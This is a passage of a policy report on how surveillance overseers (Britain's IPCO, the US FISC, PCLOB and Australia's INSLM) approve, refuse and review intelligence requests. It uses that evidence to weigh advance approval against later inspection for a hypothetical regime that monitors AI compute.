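British Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, about one in 550. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) also refuses few applications outright, but in 2025 its judges changed or cut back more than a third of the surveillance and search orders the government proposed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) can only recommend changes. Legislators have adopted some of their proposals, occasionally after many years, and most readily when the relevant law was about to expire.

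### British refusals

IPCO publishes how many applications the commissioners considered under each power and how many they refused. The table covers the four powers with at least one refusal in 2024, plus bulk interception, which collects the communications of people outside the UK on a large scale.

| Type of application | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception of messages and calls | 3,059 | 1 |
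| Targeted "equipment interference", such as hacking a phone | 3,036 | 8 |
| Holding a class of datasets about large numbers of people | 90 | 1 |
| Keeping confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients | 144 | 3 |
| Bulk interception | 27 | 0 |

Across all the powers for which IPCO reports both applications and refusals, commissioners refused about 0.2% of roughly 7,200 applications. The refusal rate was highest, at 2%, for lawyers' confidential material. In those cases the agency already has the material, so the commissioner can judge its contents instead of relying on a prediction.

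Commissioners asked for clarification in another 93 cases, a little over 1% of the total and about seven times the number they refused. In most of these 93 cases, the commissioner approved the application after the agency supplied enough information or revised it.

The officials who rule on applications for communications data, the records of who contacted whom, send back much more. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions, returning 29,129 applications (9%) for more work and rejecting only 65.

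### The rubber-stamp charge

Critics have often called the FISC a rubber stamp because it rejected so few applications in its early decades. According to Talking Points Memo, the court rejected none from 1979 through 2002 and four in 2003. The Washington Times (2018) counts 21 rejections in the roughly 40 years before Donald Trump's first inauguration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2014), a campaign group, obtained once-secret reports covering 2000 to 2013 and found that the court had approved without modification nearly all applications to use devices that log who contacts whom.

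The judges reply that weak applications rarely reach a ruling. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, wrote to two senators in October 2013 that the government alters many applications before final submission and never submits others, often after learning that a judge would not approve them (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2013). The court had just begun to count such changes. Between July and September 2013, 24.4% of the matters before the court ended with substantive changes to the information the government supplied or the powers it received. Lawfare notes that the count excluded corrections of typing errors.

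Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the letter also described court lawyers meeting government lawyers as often as two or three times a week, which could suggest that they worked "hand in glove". The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the percentage was practically useless unless people knew what kind of changes the court had demanded.

A refusal rate close to zero could mean that judges approve whatever they receive, or that they are strict and government lawyers, knowing this, have stopped sending weak applications.

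An outsider would need to see the first drafts to tell these apart. A lawyer with security clearance could compare a random sample of drafts with the final orders and count how often the judge removed a target or shortened the surveillance, and how often the judge only tidied the wording. The lawyer could also check whether different judges treated similar applications alike. Nobody has published such a study, but the FISC's annual figures allow a rough version of the first comparison.

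### Drafts and final applications

Since 2015 the court has published its own count, which includes proposals the government dropped after learning that the judge would not grant them. The Justice Department counts only the final applications it files.

The two methods give very different results for 2017. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that the court had denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part. The Justice Department reported that it had filed 1,349 final applications for surveillance and searches, and that the court had denied none in full or in part (FPRI's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018)). The Administrative Office's count covers a few more types of application, but that does not explain a difference of 76 full or partial denials.

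emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018) rightly objected to newspaper reports that 2017 was a record year for rejections by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). Official figures for earlier decades left out proposals that the government withdrew before filing, so nobody knows how many were withdrawn.

The next table uses the court's counting method. The 2016 figures come from EPIC's *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017), and the 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The 2025 figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), which reprints the court's count beside its own.

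| Year and scope | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, all types | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2017, all types | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 |
| 2024, surveillance and searches | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025, surveillance and searches | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

(One of the 2024 applications was still waiting for a decision at the end of the year.)

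In 2025 the judges granted 61% of the proposals unchanged. The court modified only eight of the 250 final applications for electronic surveillance. Most of the changes happened between the draft and the final version, as we would expect from Walton's account.

The word "modified" covers both major and minor changes. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a change as substantive if, for example, the judge shortens the surveillance, alters the description of the target, changes the rules for handling Americans' information or requires the government to report back. A new reporting requirement may make little difference to the target. The count also leaves out cases in which the judge's questions led the government to add facts to its application without changing the proposed order.

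Partial denials are better evidence that the court doesn't simply approve whatever it receives. The court records one only when the judge approves some of the targets, places or methods and rejects others. Full and partial denials together made up 2% of proposals in 2016 and 7% in 2025, so judges refused something the government had asked for in at least 7% of cases in 2025.

But the figures show only how judges respond to what is in the file, and a court that corrects hundreds of proposed orders can still approve a badly misleading application. FISC judges approved all four of the FBI's flawed applications to monitor Carter Page, because nothing in them revealed what the FBI had left out.

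The British commissioners are harder to test this way. Their clarification rate is low, but a minister or senior officer has already approved each warrant before a commissioner reviews it, and IPCO's count leaves out the informal advice it gives agencies beforehand. The communications data figures are more useful because IPCO lists the reasons for sending applications back. Officials gave about 46,000 reasons in 2024, often several for one application. About 30% concerned whether the request was necessary or proportionate. Many of the rest concerned clerical errors, such as a wrong date or a box ticked by mistake. IPCO does not publish how many returned applications its officials later approved, so the 9% return rate can't show how much data the police went without.

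These rates matter to anyone who plans to judge a compute overseer by its refusals. Each year, the agency in the invented country makes 150 demands for customers' records and carries out 12 technical inspections. At the British refusal rate, its overseer would refuse one request about every three and a half years. At the FISC's 2025 rate of full and partial denials, it would refuse all or part of about 11 requests a year.

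An overseer may also deter agencies from making some requests at all. The FISC received 1,614 applications in 2017 and 352 in 2024. Applications may have fallen because the FBI grew more careful after the Page scandal or because it moved to other methods, but the totals can't show which.

### Limits on techniques and programs

A ruling on a method can affect many more people than a ruling on one target. ODNI (2025), the office of the US intelligence director, reports that in January 2025 the FISC refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The judge appointed an amicus, one of the court's outside advisers, to help with the new legal questions, and then found that the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor.

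The next month the court ruled on a certification that would extend Section 702 surveillance to the international drug trade. It accepted the plan in general but rejected the rules under which the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would keep and search the messages. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, information about a foreigner can count as foreign intelligence if it relates to a threat, but information about an American must be necessary for dealing with the threat. The agencies' rules left out this stricter test for Americans whose messages the drug program picks up. Both agencies added it, and the court approved the certification in April 2025 (ODNI, 2025).

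An amicus also persuaded the court to limit what the NSA can pass on about Americans when it checks foreigners who want to travel to the US. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* raises the concern that this goes too far, since border officials might not learn that a traveler has ties to an American drug smuggler. The limit has had enough effect that a supporter of the program has complained about it.

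Congress can undo such limits. According to the same article, the FISC ruled that some newer kinds of communications company did not have to assist with Section 702, and Congress then widened the definition in 2024 to cover them.

British commissioners have had less success at this level. IPCO reports that the vast majority of bulk warrants let the agencies search for the full range of purposes on a government list. It mentioned in its report for 2023 that it was discussing with the government whether that list should be more specific, and the talks had still not concluded in July 2025. IPCO has also complained repeatedly about the outdated computer systems that hold intercepted material, which the Home Office has no coherent plan to replace. A commissioner can block a warrant the same day, but the IPC has to rely on persuasion to fix these wider problems, much like the two advisory bodies.

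### The PCLOB's reports

The board's January 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had the clearest result. A majority of the board wanted the government to end the program. President Obama first narrowed it, and in June 2015, 17 months after the report, Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records. The report was only part of the reason. Edward Snowden's leaks had made the program notorious, a federal appeals court had just ruled it unlawful, and the statute used to justify it was expiring.

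In July 2014 the board reported much more favorably on Section 702, finding the core of the program lawful and valuable, and asked for narrower changes. One was that NSA and CIA analysts write down why they expected to find foreign intelligence before running a query, or search of data already collected, for information about an American. The agencies adopted that rule the next year.

The board also looked at "abouts" collection, in which the NSA collected messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one. It asked the NSA to study whether it could collect fewer such messages. The NSA gave up the practice in 2017, after breaches of the FISC's rules came to light, and Congress banned it in 2024, ten years after the board's report. The board raised the issue early, but the court probably did more to end the practice.

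The board's members split over its second report on Section 702, in September 2023. The three Democrats recommended that agencies get the FISC's approval for searches about Americans. CyberScoop reported that this put the board at odds with the White House. The two Republicans dissented, and one of them, Beth Williams, is now the board's only member. Civil liberties groups welcomed the recommendation, though one critic told Reason that the report did not go nearly far enough.

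Congress had to renew Section 702 in April 2024, seven months later. A House amendment containing the majority's main proposal, a warrant requirement for such searches, failed on a tie, 212 to 212 (Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026)). Had it passed, it would still have needed approval from the Senate and the president. Congress did pass weaker checks, including a requirement for approval inside the FBI before each search about an American.

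### The 2026 staff report

The board's staff returned to the subject in April 2026, shortly before another renewal deadline. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) calls the program one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence. Information from it appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. FBI searches about Americans fell by 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Of the searches made between April and November 2024, 98.5% complied with the rules. The staff thought the 2024 reforms were working, but worried that agents had also begun to avoid useful searches because of the paperwork and fear of punishment for mistakes.

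Senator Ron Wyden, like civil liberties groups, objected to a report from a one-member board. His office complained in *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702* that the remaining member was a Trump appointee. Wyden also pointed to the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which concern political, media and religious organizations or prominent people in them. These rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and he said the FBI had refused to explain why.

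The complaint about membership is partly fair. No board with a quorum voted on the report, and nobody was left to write a dissent. But the board had approved the project in December 2024, while it still had a quorum. Wyden's most alarming figures also came from the report, and a staff that wanted only to please the White House could have left them out.

There are better grounds for doubting the reassuring numbers. The 87% fall depends on starting in 2023, and Nextgov reported that the FBI's searches rose by 35% in 2025. The 98.5% compliance rate covers only part of 2024, so it can't show whether the later sensitive searches were proper. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, also warned that the FBI's improved record had a large exception, because the FBI had skipped legally required approvals for one search tool. The Justice Department now treats use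 of that tool as a search, and the FBI has to record it.

The Volokh Conspiracy thought the report made a strong case for renewing Section 702. Congress let it lapse in June anyway.

### The Monitor's recommendations

Bret Walker, Australia's first Monitor, recommended in 2012 that Parliament abolish a power to detain people for questioning. ASIO, the security service, could ask for a warrant to hold someone for up to a week, even a person it did not suspect of terrorism. It had never used the power, but Parliament extended it in 2014. A later Monitor, Roger Gyles, repeated Walker's recommendation in 2016, and Parliament abolished the power in December 2020. The same law widened ASIO's remaining power to question people, adding espionage and foreign interference to the subjects it covered and lowering the minimum age from 16 to 14.

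In 2020 James Renwick, then the Monitor, reviewed the industry-assistance notices that Australia had introduced two years earlier. These notices can require a communications company to help an agency access encrypted data or to build a new way of accessing it. Agency heads could issue some of the notices and the Attorney-General others, without independent approval. Renwick wanted a new division of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to approve them, led by a retired judge and with technical experts among its members. The government had not created the division by the time Parliament replaced the tribunal with a new one in 2024. Of all the Monitor's proposals, this one is the closest to compute monitoring, because it concerns orders to technology companies.

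Jake Blight's 2024 review of official secrecy offences got a faster response. About five months later, the government agreed, fully or in part, with 12 of his 15 recommendations, according to TheLawyerMag's *Law Council of Australia praises federal government response to secrecy offences review*. It promised to stop using a document's security classification to define a crime, and to narrow the offences for people outside government. A bill to change the law was still before Parliament in mid-2026.

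Blight's report of July 2026 made 20 recommendations about espionage, foreign interference and sabotage laws. He told LSJ Online that Parliament had made the laws too broad in 2018, when it created 28 offences. One of them carries up to 20 years in prison and could cover a journalist who publishes a story about war crimes. For another, agencies could not think of any act that only that offence would cover. He also wanted some new offences, such as one for foreign governments that pressure people to return from Australia by threatening their families. The government had not responded when he spoke to LSJ Online.

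Some of the Monitor's reports never receive a formal response. The Attorney-General's Department says in *Reports of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)* that either a report needed no response, or the government considered its recommendations or dealt with them in later legislation. The department doesn't say which explanation applies to which report, so a reader can't tell whether the government considered a proposal and rejected it or passed other laws instead.

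### Which body changed what?

Individual approval has produced the quickest changes, though usually modest ones. A judge can shorten an order or remove a target before surveillance begins, but the next application is judged under the same law. The FISC has made larger changes when reviewing a whole program or a new technique. The drug-trade ruling changed the agencies' rules in less than two months. British commissioners also approve bulk warrants, but in 2024 they refused none of the 27 for bulk interception, and their attempt to make the purposes more specific had no quick result.

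The advisory bodies have contributed to changes in statutes, which judges and commissioners cannot make. Their successes have involved laws with expiry dates. Congress ended the phone records program in 2015 when the law behind it was expiring, and it tightened the rules for FBI searches in 2024 when Section 702 was about to expire. Australia's Parliament extended the expiry date of the detention power several times before abolishing the power in 2020. The law on industry-assistance notices has no expiry date, and no vote forced the government to respond to Renwick.

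This probably has more to do with when powers expire than with the quality of the advice. When a power is about to expire, the agencies need a new law, so legislators who want safeguards can bargain for them and use a reviewer's report to decide what to ask for. Without a deadline, a government that likes the existing power can ignore the reviewer's recommendations.

An expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will follow overseers' advice, as the lapse of Section 702 showed. A new statute may not change what officials do, either. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' Section 702 messages in certain criminal investigations, but according to Goitein, the FBI never complied.

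## Should compute monitoring be approved in advance or checked afterwards?

Advance approval is most useful when officials want to do something secret, intrusive and irreversible. It is much less useful for routine sales reports and customer lists, because a judge who had to approve thousands of ordinary entries would soon stop reading them. Inspectors can check afterwards how officials used the reports and lists. The right approach is harder to decide for a demand for one customer's records, which is more intrusive than a routine report and much more common than a technical inspection.

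### What decides the choice

The more an official stands to learn from a request, the more it matters that someone else reviews it first. An agency can refund a wrongful fine, but an official who wrongly reads a company's training plans still knows them afterwards.

It also matters whether a company will find out that it is being monitored. A customer may never learn that its provider has handed over its file, so someone else has to consider the customer's interests without being asked.

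The number of decisions limits how much attention each can get. An oversight body can give a careful hearing to each of three requests a week, but not to each of 8,000 entries a year.

Delay usually does less harm in compute monitoring than in other surveillance. Police who miss a suspect's phone call cannot record it later, but a cloud provider's billing records will still exist next week, and the agency could order the provider to preserve them while approval is pending. A 100-day training run will still be going after a week's wait. But a week is far too long if someone is using rented chips for a cyberattack, so the law needs a separate emergency procedure.

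### From routine reports to cut-off orders

The table applies these considerations to the stages of compute monitoring.

| Stage | Before the government acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | No approval for paperwork or random site visits; a trained official approves visits to a chosen company | Inspectors sample the files and visits |
| Identification of cloud customers | No approval for each customer | Inspectors check who searched the lists, and why |
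| Reports of large training runs | No approval for each report | Inspectors check searches and sharing with other agencies |
| A demand for one customer's records | A trained official approves it; a judge takes unusual cases | Inspectors compare the demand with what the provider sent |
| Technical inspection of a workload | A judge approves it, with advice from an independent engineer | The engineer checks what the agency examined and kept |
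| An order to cut off service | A judge approves it, after hearing the customer if possible | The customer can appeal; inspectors check the agency's facts |

In the first three stages, only visits to a chosen company would involve individual approval, though a court might still have to approve the program as a whole. Random visits need less approval than chosen ones because an official who cannot pick the site cannot use a visit to harass a particular company.

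Some searches of the routine reports could still need permission. In Britain, according to IPCO, analysts need a Judicial Commissioner's approval before they examine the content of bulk intercepts to find a journalist's confidential material or sources. Commissioners gave eight such approvals in 2024. A compute law could require similar approval for searches about a company that is suing the agency.

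A cut-off order should probably need advance approval even though the customer can challenge it in court, because a court may take weeks and a small company that cannot run its product may not last that long. Unlike a judge who approves wiretaps, the judge can usually hear the customer's side first, since the customer will find out about the cut-off anyway. If a warning might lead the customer to copy a dangerous model elsewhere, the judge could block transfers out of the data center until the hearing.

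### Britain's 900 requests a day

Britain's experience suggests that approving every records demand need not create a backlog, because it handles far more of them than a compute agency is likely to make. In 2024, its authorities obtained 345,567 authorizations for communications data and sent 329,098 applications to IPCO, or about 900 a day.

The officials who decide these applications are not judges. New ones take a six-week induction course, and staff discuss real cases in regular practice sessions. An investigator might ask who owns a phone number or which numbers a suspect called. The official checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, whether it covers the right dates, and how much it would reveal about people not under suspicion. The official can approve the application, reject it or, much more often, send it back for more work.

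The investigator also grades the request by urgency. IPCO aims to decide urgent applications within six working hours, less urgent ones by the end of the next working day and routine ones by the end of the sixth working day. The authorities handle the most urgent cases themselves. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner set these targets and can lengthen them. IPCO has warned that further budget cuts may make him do so, while applications are growing by about 10% a year.

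The share of applications marked for a decision within six hours more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. This delayed routine requests, and inspectors found that some authorities were using this urgent grade improperly. After IPCO raised the problem with them, the share fell to 18% by November. Officials at a compute agency would have the same reason to mark requests as urgent, so the overseer should be able to downgrade them.

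In the British system, authorities can approve national security requests internally, without going to IPCO, and this gap matters more for compute. National security was the stated purpose of about 10,700 authorizations in 2024. IPCO approved 291,345 applications that year, which suggests that roughly 54,000 of that year's authorizations, including urgent ones, never went through it. The figure is approximate because IPCO collects the totals for authorizations and approved applications in different ways.

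Governments justify most compute monitoring on national security grounds. If a country copied the British rules word for word, including the exemption for national security requests, its approval office might never receive a compute request. To prevent this, the law would have to leave out the exemption.

### How many judges would it take?

The agency in the invented country makes 165 individual decisions a year: 150 demands for records, 12 technical inspections and 3 cut-off orders. Britain's Judicial Commissioners make roughly 7,200 approval decisions a year, and since October 2024 there have been 13 commissioners, each working 80 days. If they spent all that time on approvals, they would decide about seven cases a day. At that rate, the compute cases would take

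$$165 \times \frac{13 \times 80}{7{,}200} \approx 24$$

days of a judge's time each year. For most of 2024, Britain had 15 commissioners working 90 days each, which would give about 31 days instead.

Both results are rough. The commissioners also spent some of their days on 3,265 reviews of decisions to seek data from American companies and on helping with inspections, so they spent less time on each approval than calculated. A judge would probably need longer for a compute case, at least at first. If each technical inspection and cut-off order took two full days, and each records demand took as long as a British warrant, the total would be about 52 days, still less than the 80 days one commissioner works in a year. The country would nevertheless need a few judges, since one person cannot always be available.

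The cost of judges is therefore a weak argument against advance approval. A shortage of cases may be the harder problem. If trained officials decided the 150 records demands, the judges would see only 15 cases a year, which would give them little practice in a job that requires understanding AI data centers.

### Australia's review of hacking warrants

Australia has the same problem with its police hacking powers. Hacking warrants are rare, secret and technical, which makes them more like an inspection of a company's workload than British requests for phone records are. According to the Parliament of Australia, the federal police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission obtained 25 warrants and 23 extensions between September 2021 and December 2024.

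The July 2025 review by Jake Blight, Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), found that these powers had helped police against serious crime in cases where other warrants would probably have failed. But he called the approval system "not fit for purpose". Tribunal members had issued all the warrants he examined, although judges could have issued some of them. The approval procedure was also designed for physical searches, which a householder can see. It suited hacking badly because a hacking warrant can collect far more and the suspect may not notice.

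He proposed that retired judges issue the warrants, or serving judges if the government would not accept that. An independent secretariat would assign each application to a judge. The law would require agencies to disclose facts that weakened their case. A public interest monitor would comment on applications and tell the judge what inspectors had found in earlier cases. The monitor would also point out when a judge needed technical advice, which independent experts would provide. These reminders are useful because a judge who doesn't understand a technology may not know when to ask for help.

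In its reply, tabled on February 10, 2026, the government agreed to 4 of the 21 recommendations, agreed to parts of 2 and "noted" the other 15 (Australian Government, 2025). The four recommendations it accepted let the police keep all three powers, let the Criminal Intelligence Commission keep two of them, and lengthened one type of warrant from 90 days to six months. Blight had made all four conditional on the new approval system, which the government noted but put off.

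Ministers gave several reasons. They wanted the same rules for all electronic surveillance, and said they would consider Blight's plan as part of a wider reform, which began in 2020 and was supposed to take two years. They worried that a public interest monitor might slow down urgent warrants. They also said that Blight had found no evidence of agencies being less than candid in their applications. That is weak reassurance, because without a public interest monitor or a technical adviser, few people outside the agencies could notice a lack of candour. In Britain, MI5's false account of its dealings with the BBC went uncorrected for years even with special advocates asking questions.

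The government argued more convincingly that a separate body would be hard to maintain for so few warrants, as Blight himself acknowledged. The hypothetical compute agency would make about 11 times as many decisions a year as Australia's hacking warrants require, which is still a small caseload. A country could avoid this problem by giving compute cases to an office that already approves other warrants and adding engineers to it.

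Australia's hacking powers were due to expire on September 4, 2026. A law extending them to September 2029 received Royal Assent nine days before the deadline, according to George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts*. The law also ended the Criminal Intelligence Commission's power to disrupt data, which the commission had never used. It left retired judges, public interest monitors and independent technical advice to the wider reform. The Law Council of Australia, in *Crimes and Other Legislation (Omnibus No. 1) Bill 2026 (Cth)*, objected to extending the powers without fixing how warrants are issued.

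Expiry dates have often helped overseers get their recommendations adopted, but this one did not. Although Parliament had the Monitor's report and could have used the deadline to bargain for changes, it renewed the powers under the approval system he had criticized.

### What inspections find

A judge who approves a request in advance relies on the agency's account of what it intends to collect and why, and cannot know whether the agency will keep to it. An inspector who arrives six months later can see what the agency collected, who read it and whether it was useful.

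Inspections can also find activities that nobody sought approval for. In 2023 IPCO's inspectors discovered that MI5 had arrangements for companies to hand over data voluntarily. Some of the companies were partly telecommunications operators, and under the government's code of practice, agencies should not invite operators to disclose communications data voluntarily. MI5 argued that customers could expect such sharing because the law allowed it, and GCHQ agreed. Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, called it "wholly unrealistic" to suppose that customers knew the legislation, and ruled that both agencies had made an error.

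A compute agency could do the same thing. An official could ask a cloud provider for a customer's file without making a formal demand, so there would be nothing for a judge to approve. A provider that needed export licenses might not want to refuse. Only an inspector with access to the agency's emails and the provider's records would be likely to find out.

The British case also shows that inspectors may expose a practice without stopping it. Leveson accepted that the rule was unworkable if followed strictly, because so many companies now count as telecommunications operators. The government responded to the inspectors' findings by removing the rule from the code in June 2025, which made the practice easier to continue.

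A judge who approves collection in advance can't tell from that process how well the agency will look after the material. In 2023, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their laptops, tablets and memory sticks, and each agency was unable to find a considerable number of them. Some of the missing devices may have held top-secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. The agencies have since introduced a tracking system. A judge's approval of the collection would be little comfort to a company whose training data or code had been on one of those devices.

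Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so what they find depends on how common a problem is. Suppose officials in the invented country search the quarterly reports 3,000 times a year, and an inspector checks 300 of those searches at random. If 30 of the 3,000 were improper, the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding at least one:

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

If only one search was improper, the chance of finding it is 10%. A random sample is good at revealing bad habits but will probably miss a single official who looks up a relative's employer. To catch that official, the inspector would have to look for odd searches, such as those with no case number.

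Sampling also requires a log of the searches. Britain has a newer type of warrant, approved by a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, that lets intelligence agencies search datasets held by other organizations. IPCO says it may be technically impossible to audit some of that access, and the agencies do not want to leave a trail showing whom they are interested in. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers keep their own measurements. If officials could search those measurements remotely, the agency would hold fewer files, but an inspector might likewise have no record of what it had looked at. A compute law would need to require a log that the overseer, but not the provider, can read.

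### Why Britain uses both

Anderson called for judges to approve warrants. A panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense research institute, combined this with the minister's signature to create the double lock. Parliament adopted the double lock in 2016 and also kept checks after the fact.

In Britain, some surveillance needs independent approval in advance, while some is checked independently only afterwards. Police need a Judicial Commissioner's approval before they bug a home, but their own senior officers can approve covertly following someone in the street. Authorities approved 7,157 operations of the second type in 2024, and IPCO's inspectors review them afterwards. The division is not always this logical. In the same year, ministers signed 436 warrants for intelligence agencies to interfere with property or radio signals, under a 1994 law that requires no commissioner's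 approval.

Where both checks apply, each can improve the other. IPCO is building software that will let commissioners mark a warrant for inspectors to examine later. If a commissioner has doubts about how an agency will handle some data, but not enough to refuse the warrant, they will be able to approve it and have inspectors check how the data was handled.

Having one office do both jobs carries some risk. An inspector who finds that a warrant was a mistake is criticizing a judge in the same organization. Since October 2024, the commissioners have also helped more with inspections. A compute overseer could reduce the risk by keeping judges away from inspections of cases they had approved, although this would be awkward with only two or three judges.

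Britain combines advance approval and later inspection most closely when police want to keep an officer undercover for more than a year. IPCO inspects the operation at about nine months and writes a report. A Judicial Commissioner then decides whether the officer can continue. The commissioner can see what the officer has done so far, so the police can no longer rely only on what they hope to learn.

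The same method would suit an agency that wanted to keep watching a company's data center. The first approval could last three months, and an engineer would examine the readings the agency had collected before any renewal. If the agency had said it was looking for a large training run and three months of power data showed none, the judge would have a good reason to refuse the renewal.

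## Should one approval cover a whole program or each company?

One approval can sensibly cover the routine reports that cloud providers file on all their customers. No official has singled out any of those customers, so a judge would have nothing to decide about each one. But when an official searches the reports for a particular company, a judge should make a separate decision about that company.

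The best-known approval of a whole program is under Section 702 in the United States, which let agencies collect foreigners' messages from US companies without a court order for each person. Britain has several types of warrant that fall between approval of a whole program and approval for each person.

### How a Section 702 certification works

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit one or more signed certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The heads of the agencies that will receive the collected messages add sworn statements. Each certification describes a category of intelligence that the agencies want to collect by targeting foreigners abroad. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists the four categories the court has approved so far: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread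 of weapons of mass destruction, and the drug trade.

Three sets of rules accompany the certifications. Targeting procedures set out how analysts check that someone is a foreigner outside the US who is likely to have, receive or send information in an approved category. Minimization procedures limit what the agencies keep and share about Americans. Querying procedures require that any search of the messages already collected be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and that the agencies record every search term linked to an American.

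The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes one of these reviews. The government filed three certifications on January 17, 2025. Four days later the judge appointed two outside lawyers as amici to address, among other questions, the scope of a new legal definition of drug intelligence. They filed their brief in February, the government replied, and the judge approved the certifications on March 18, the last day the law allowed.

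The judge must decide whether each certification contains everything the statute requires, and whether the procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge also considers how well the agencies have followed their earlier procedures, relying largely on the agencies' own reports of mistakes. If the judge finds a defect, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop using the certification. Under the Fourth Amendment, the judge weighs the government's need for the intelligence against the intrusion on privacy. The judge weighs these for the program as a whole, whereas a British commissioner reviewing a targeted warrant asks whether that particular intrusion is proportionate.

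Once the court approves, the Attorney General and the intelligence director can send directives to American communications companies. A company must hand over the targets' messages unless it successfully challenges the directive in court. To add a target, an analyst picks a phone number or email address and writes down why its user qualifies. According to the government's guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, three specially trained NSA analysts review each proposal before collection starts, and the Justice Department later checks the record of every decision.

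### No finding about any one target

No judge approves the individual targets. Two of the three certifications in January 2025 came to the court with an exhibit identifying targeted people and entities, but the judge made no individual findings about them, and analysts could add others during the year without going back to court.

ODNI estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, compared with 606 under the FISC's individual orders. If the court's 11 judges had divided the program's targets among themselves and worked on nothing else for 250 days, each judge would have had to decide

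$$\frac{349{,}823}{11 \times 250} \approx 127$$

cases a day. Many of the targets would also have failed the test for an individual order, because a Section 702 target doesn't have to be an agent of a foreign power. Individual approval would therefore have made the program much smaller as well as slower.

A judge who reviews a whole program can examine its rules more thoroughly than one who has a few days for a single wiretap. In February 2025, for example, the FISC rejected rules for a new certification on the drug trade, though they were similar to rules it had approved for other certifications. Those certifications mostly concerned foreign powers and their agents, whereas the new one let the NSA target any foreigner abroad who was likely to have information about the drug trade. The judge reasoned that such people would also write about many other things, sometimes to Americans, so the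 agencies needed stricter rules on what they kept and searched. The judge could reach this conclusion from the breadth of the category, without examining each target.

The weakness of approving a whole program is that the program can expand between reviews. The number of Section 702 targets rose by 20% in 2025, and no judge had to approve any of the additional targets individually. The analysts may have been right about all of them, but only executive branch employees checked their individual decisions.

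### The approval that outlived its law

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress passed two short extensions while members argued about searches for Americans' messages. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) reports that the House voted 235 to 191 on April 29 for a three-year renewal. House leaders had attached to the bill an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had already said was unacceptable. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47 to 52 on June 5, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The statute lapsed on June 12.

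The surveillance continued anyway because, according to the Congressional Research Service, an older transition law keeps any Section 702 order or directive already in force valid until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and their aides say that in March the FISC had approved the program for another year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the order was still secret in early December and cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, though he worried that companies might begin to refuse.

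By early December Congress had still not renewed Section 702. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants Republicans to renew it before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes his prediction that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms.

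Republican Senator Mike Rounds has proposed using the annual defense bill, which may also include the Chip Security Act. But that bill was in trouble, partly because of divisions over the war with Iran. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that negotiators were considering attaching the defense bill to a measure to keep the government funded after December 11.

The March approval could therefore remain in force for nine months after the law expired, whereas an individual order against an American would have run out within 90 days. A transition period makes some sense, since agencies shouldn't have to abandon an urgent investigation overnight. But expiry dates have given legislators some of their best chances to win safeguards, and this one became much less pressing once the court had approved another year of collection. A compute law could make every certification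 end 60 days after the law itself. That would give the agency time to close its open cases and delete the remaining files, while ensuring that the power ended if legislators let it expire.

### British warrants for groups and datasets

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows a "thematic" warrant, which covers a group of people who share a purpose or activity, or several people in a single investigation. The warrant must name or describe as many of them as is reasonably practicable. A senior official acting for the minister can usually add names later, and must notify a Judicial Commissioner but normally doesn't need the commissioner's approval.

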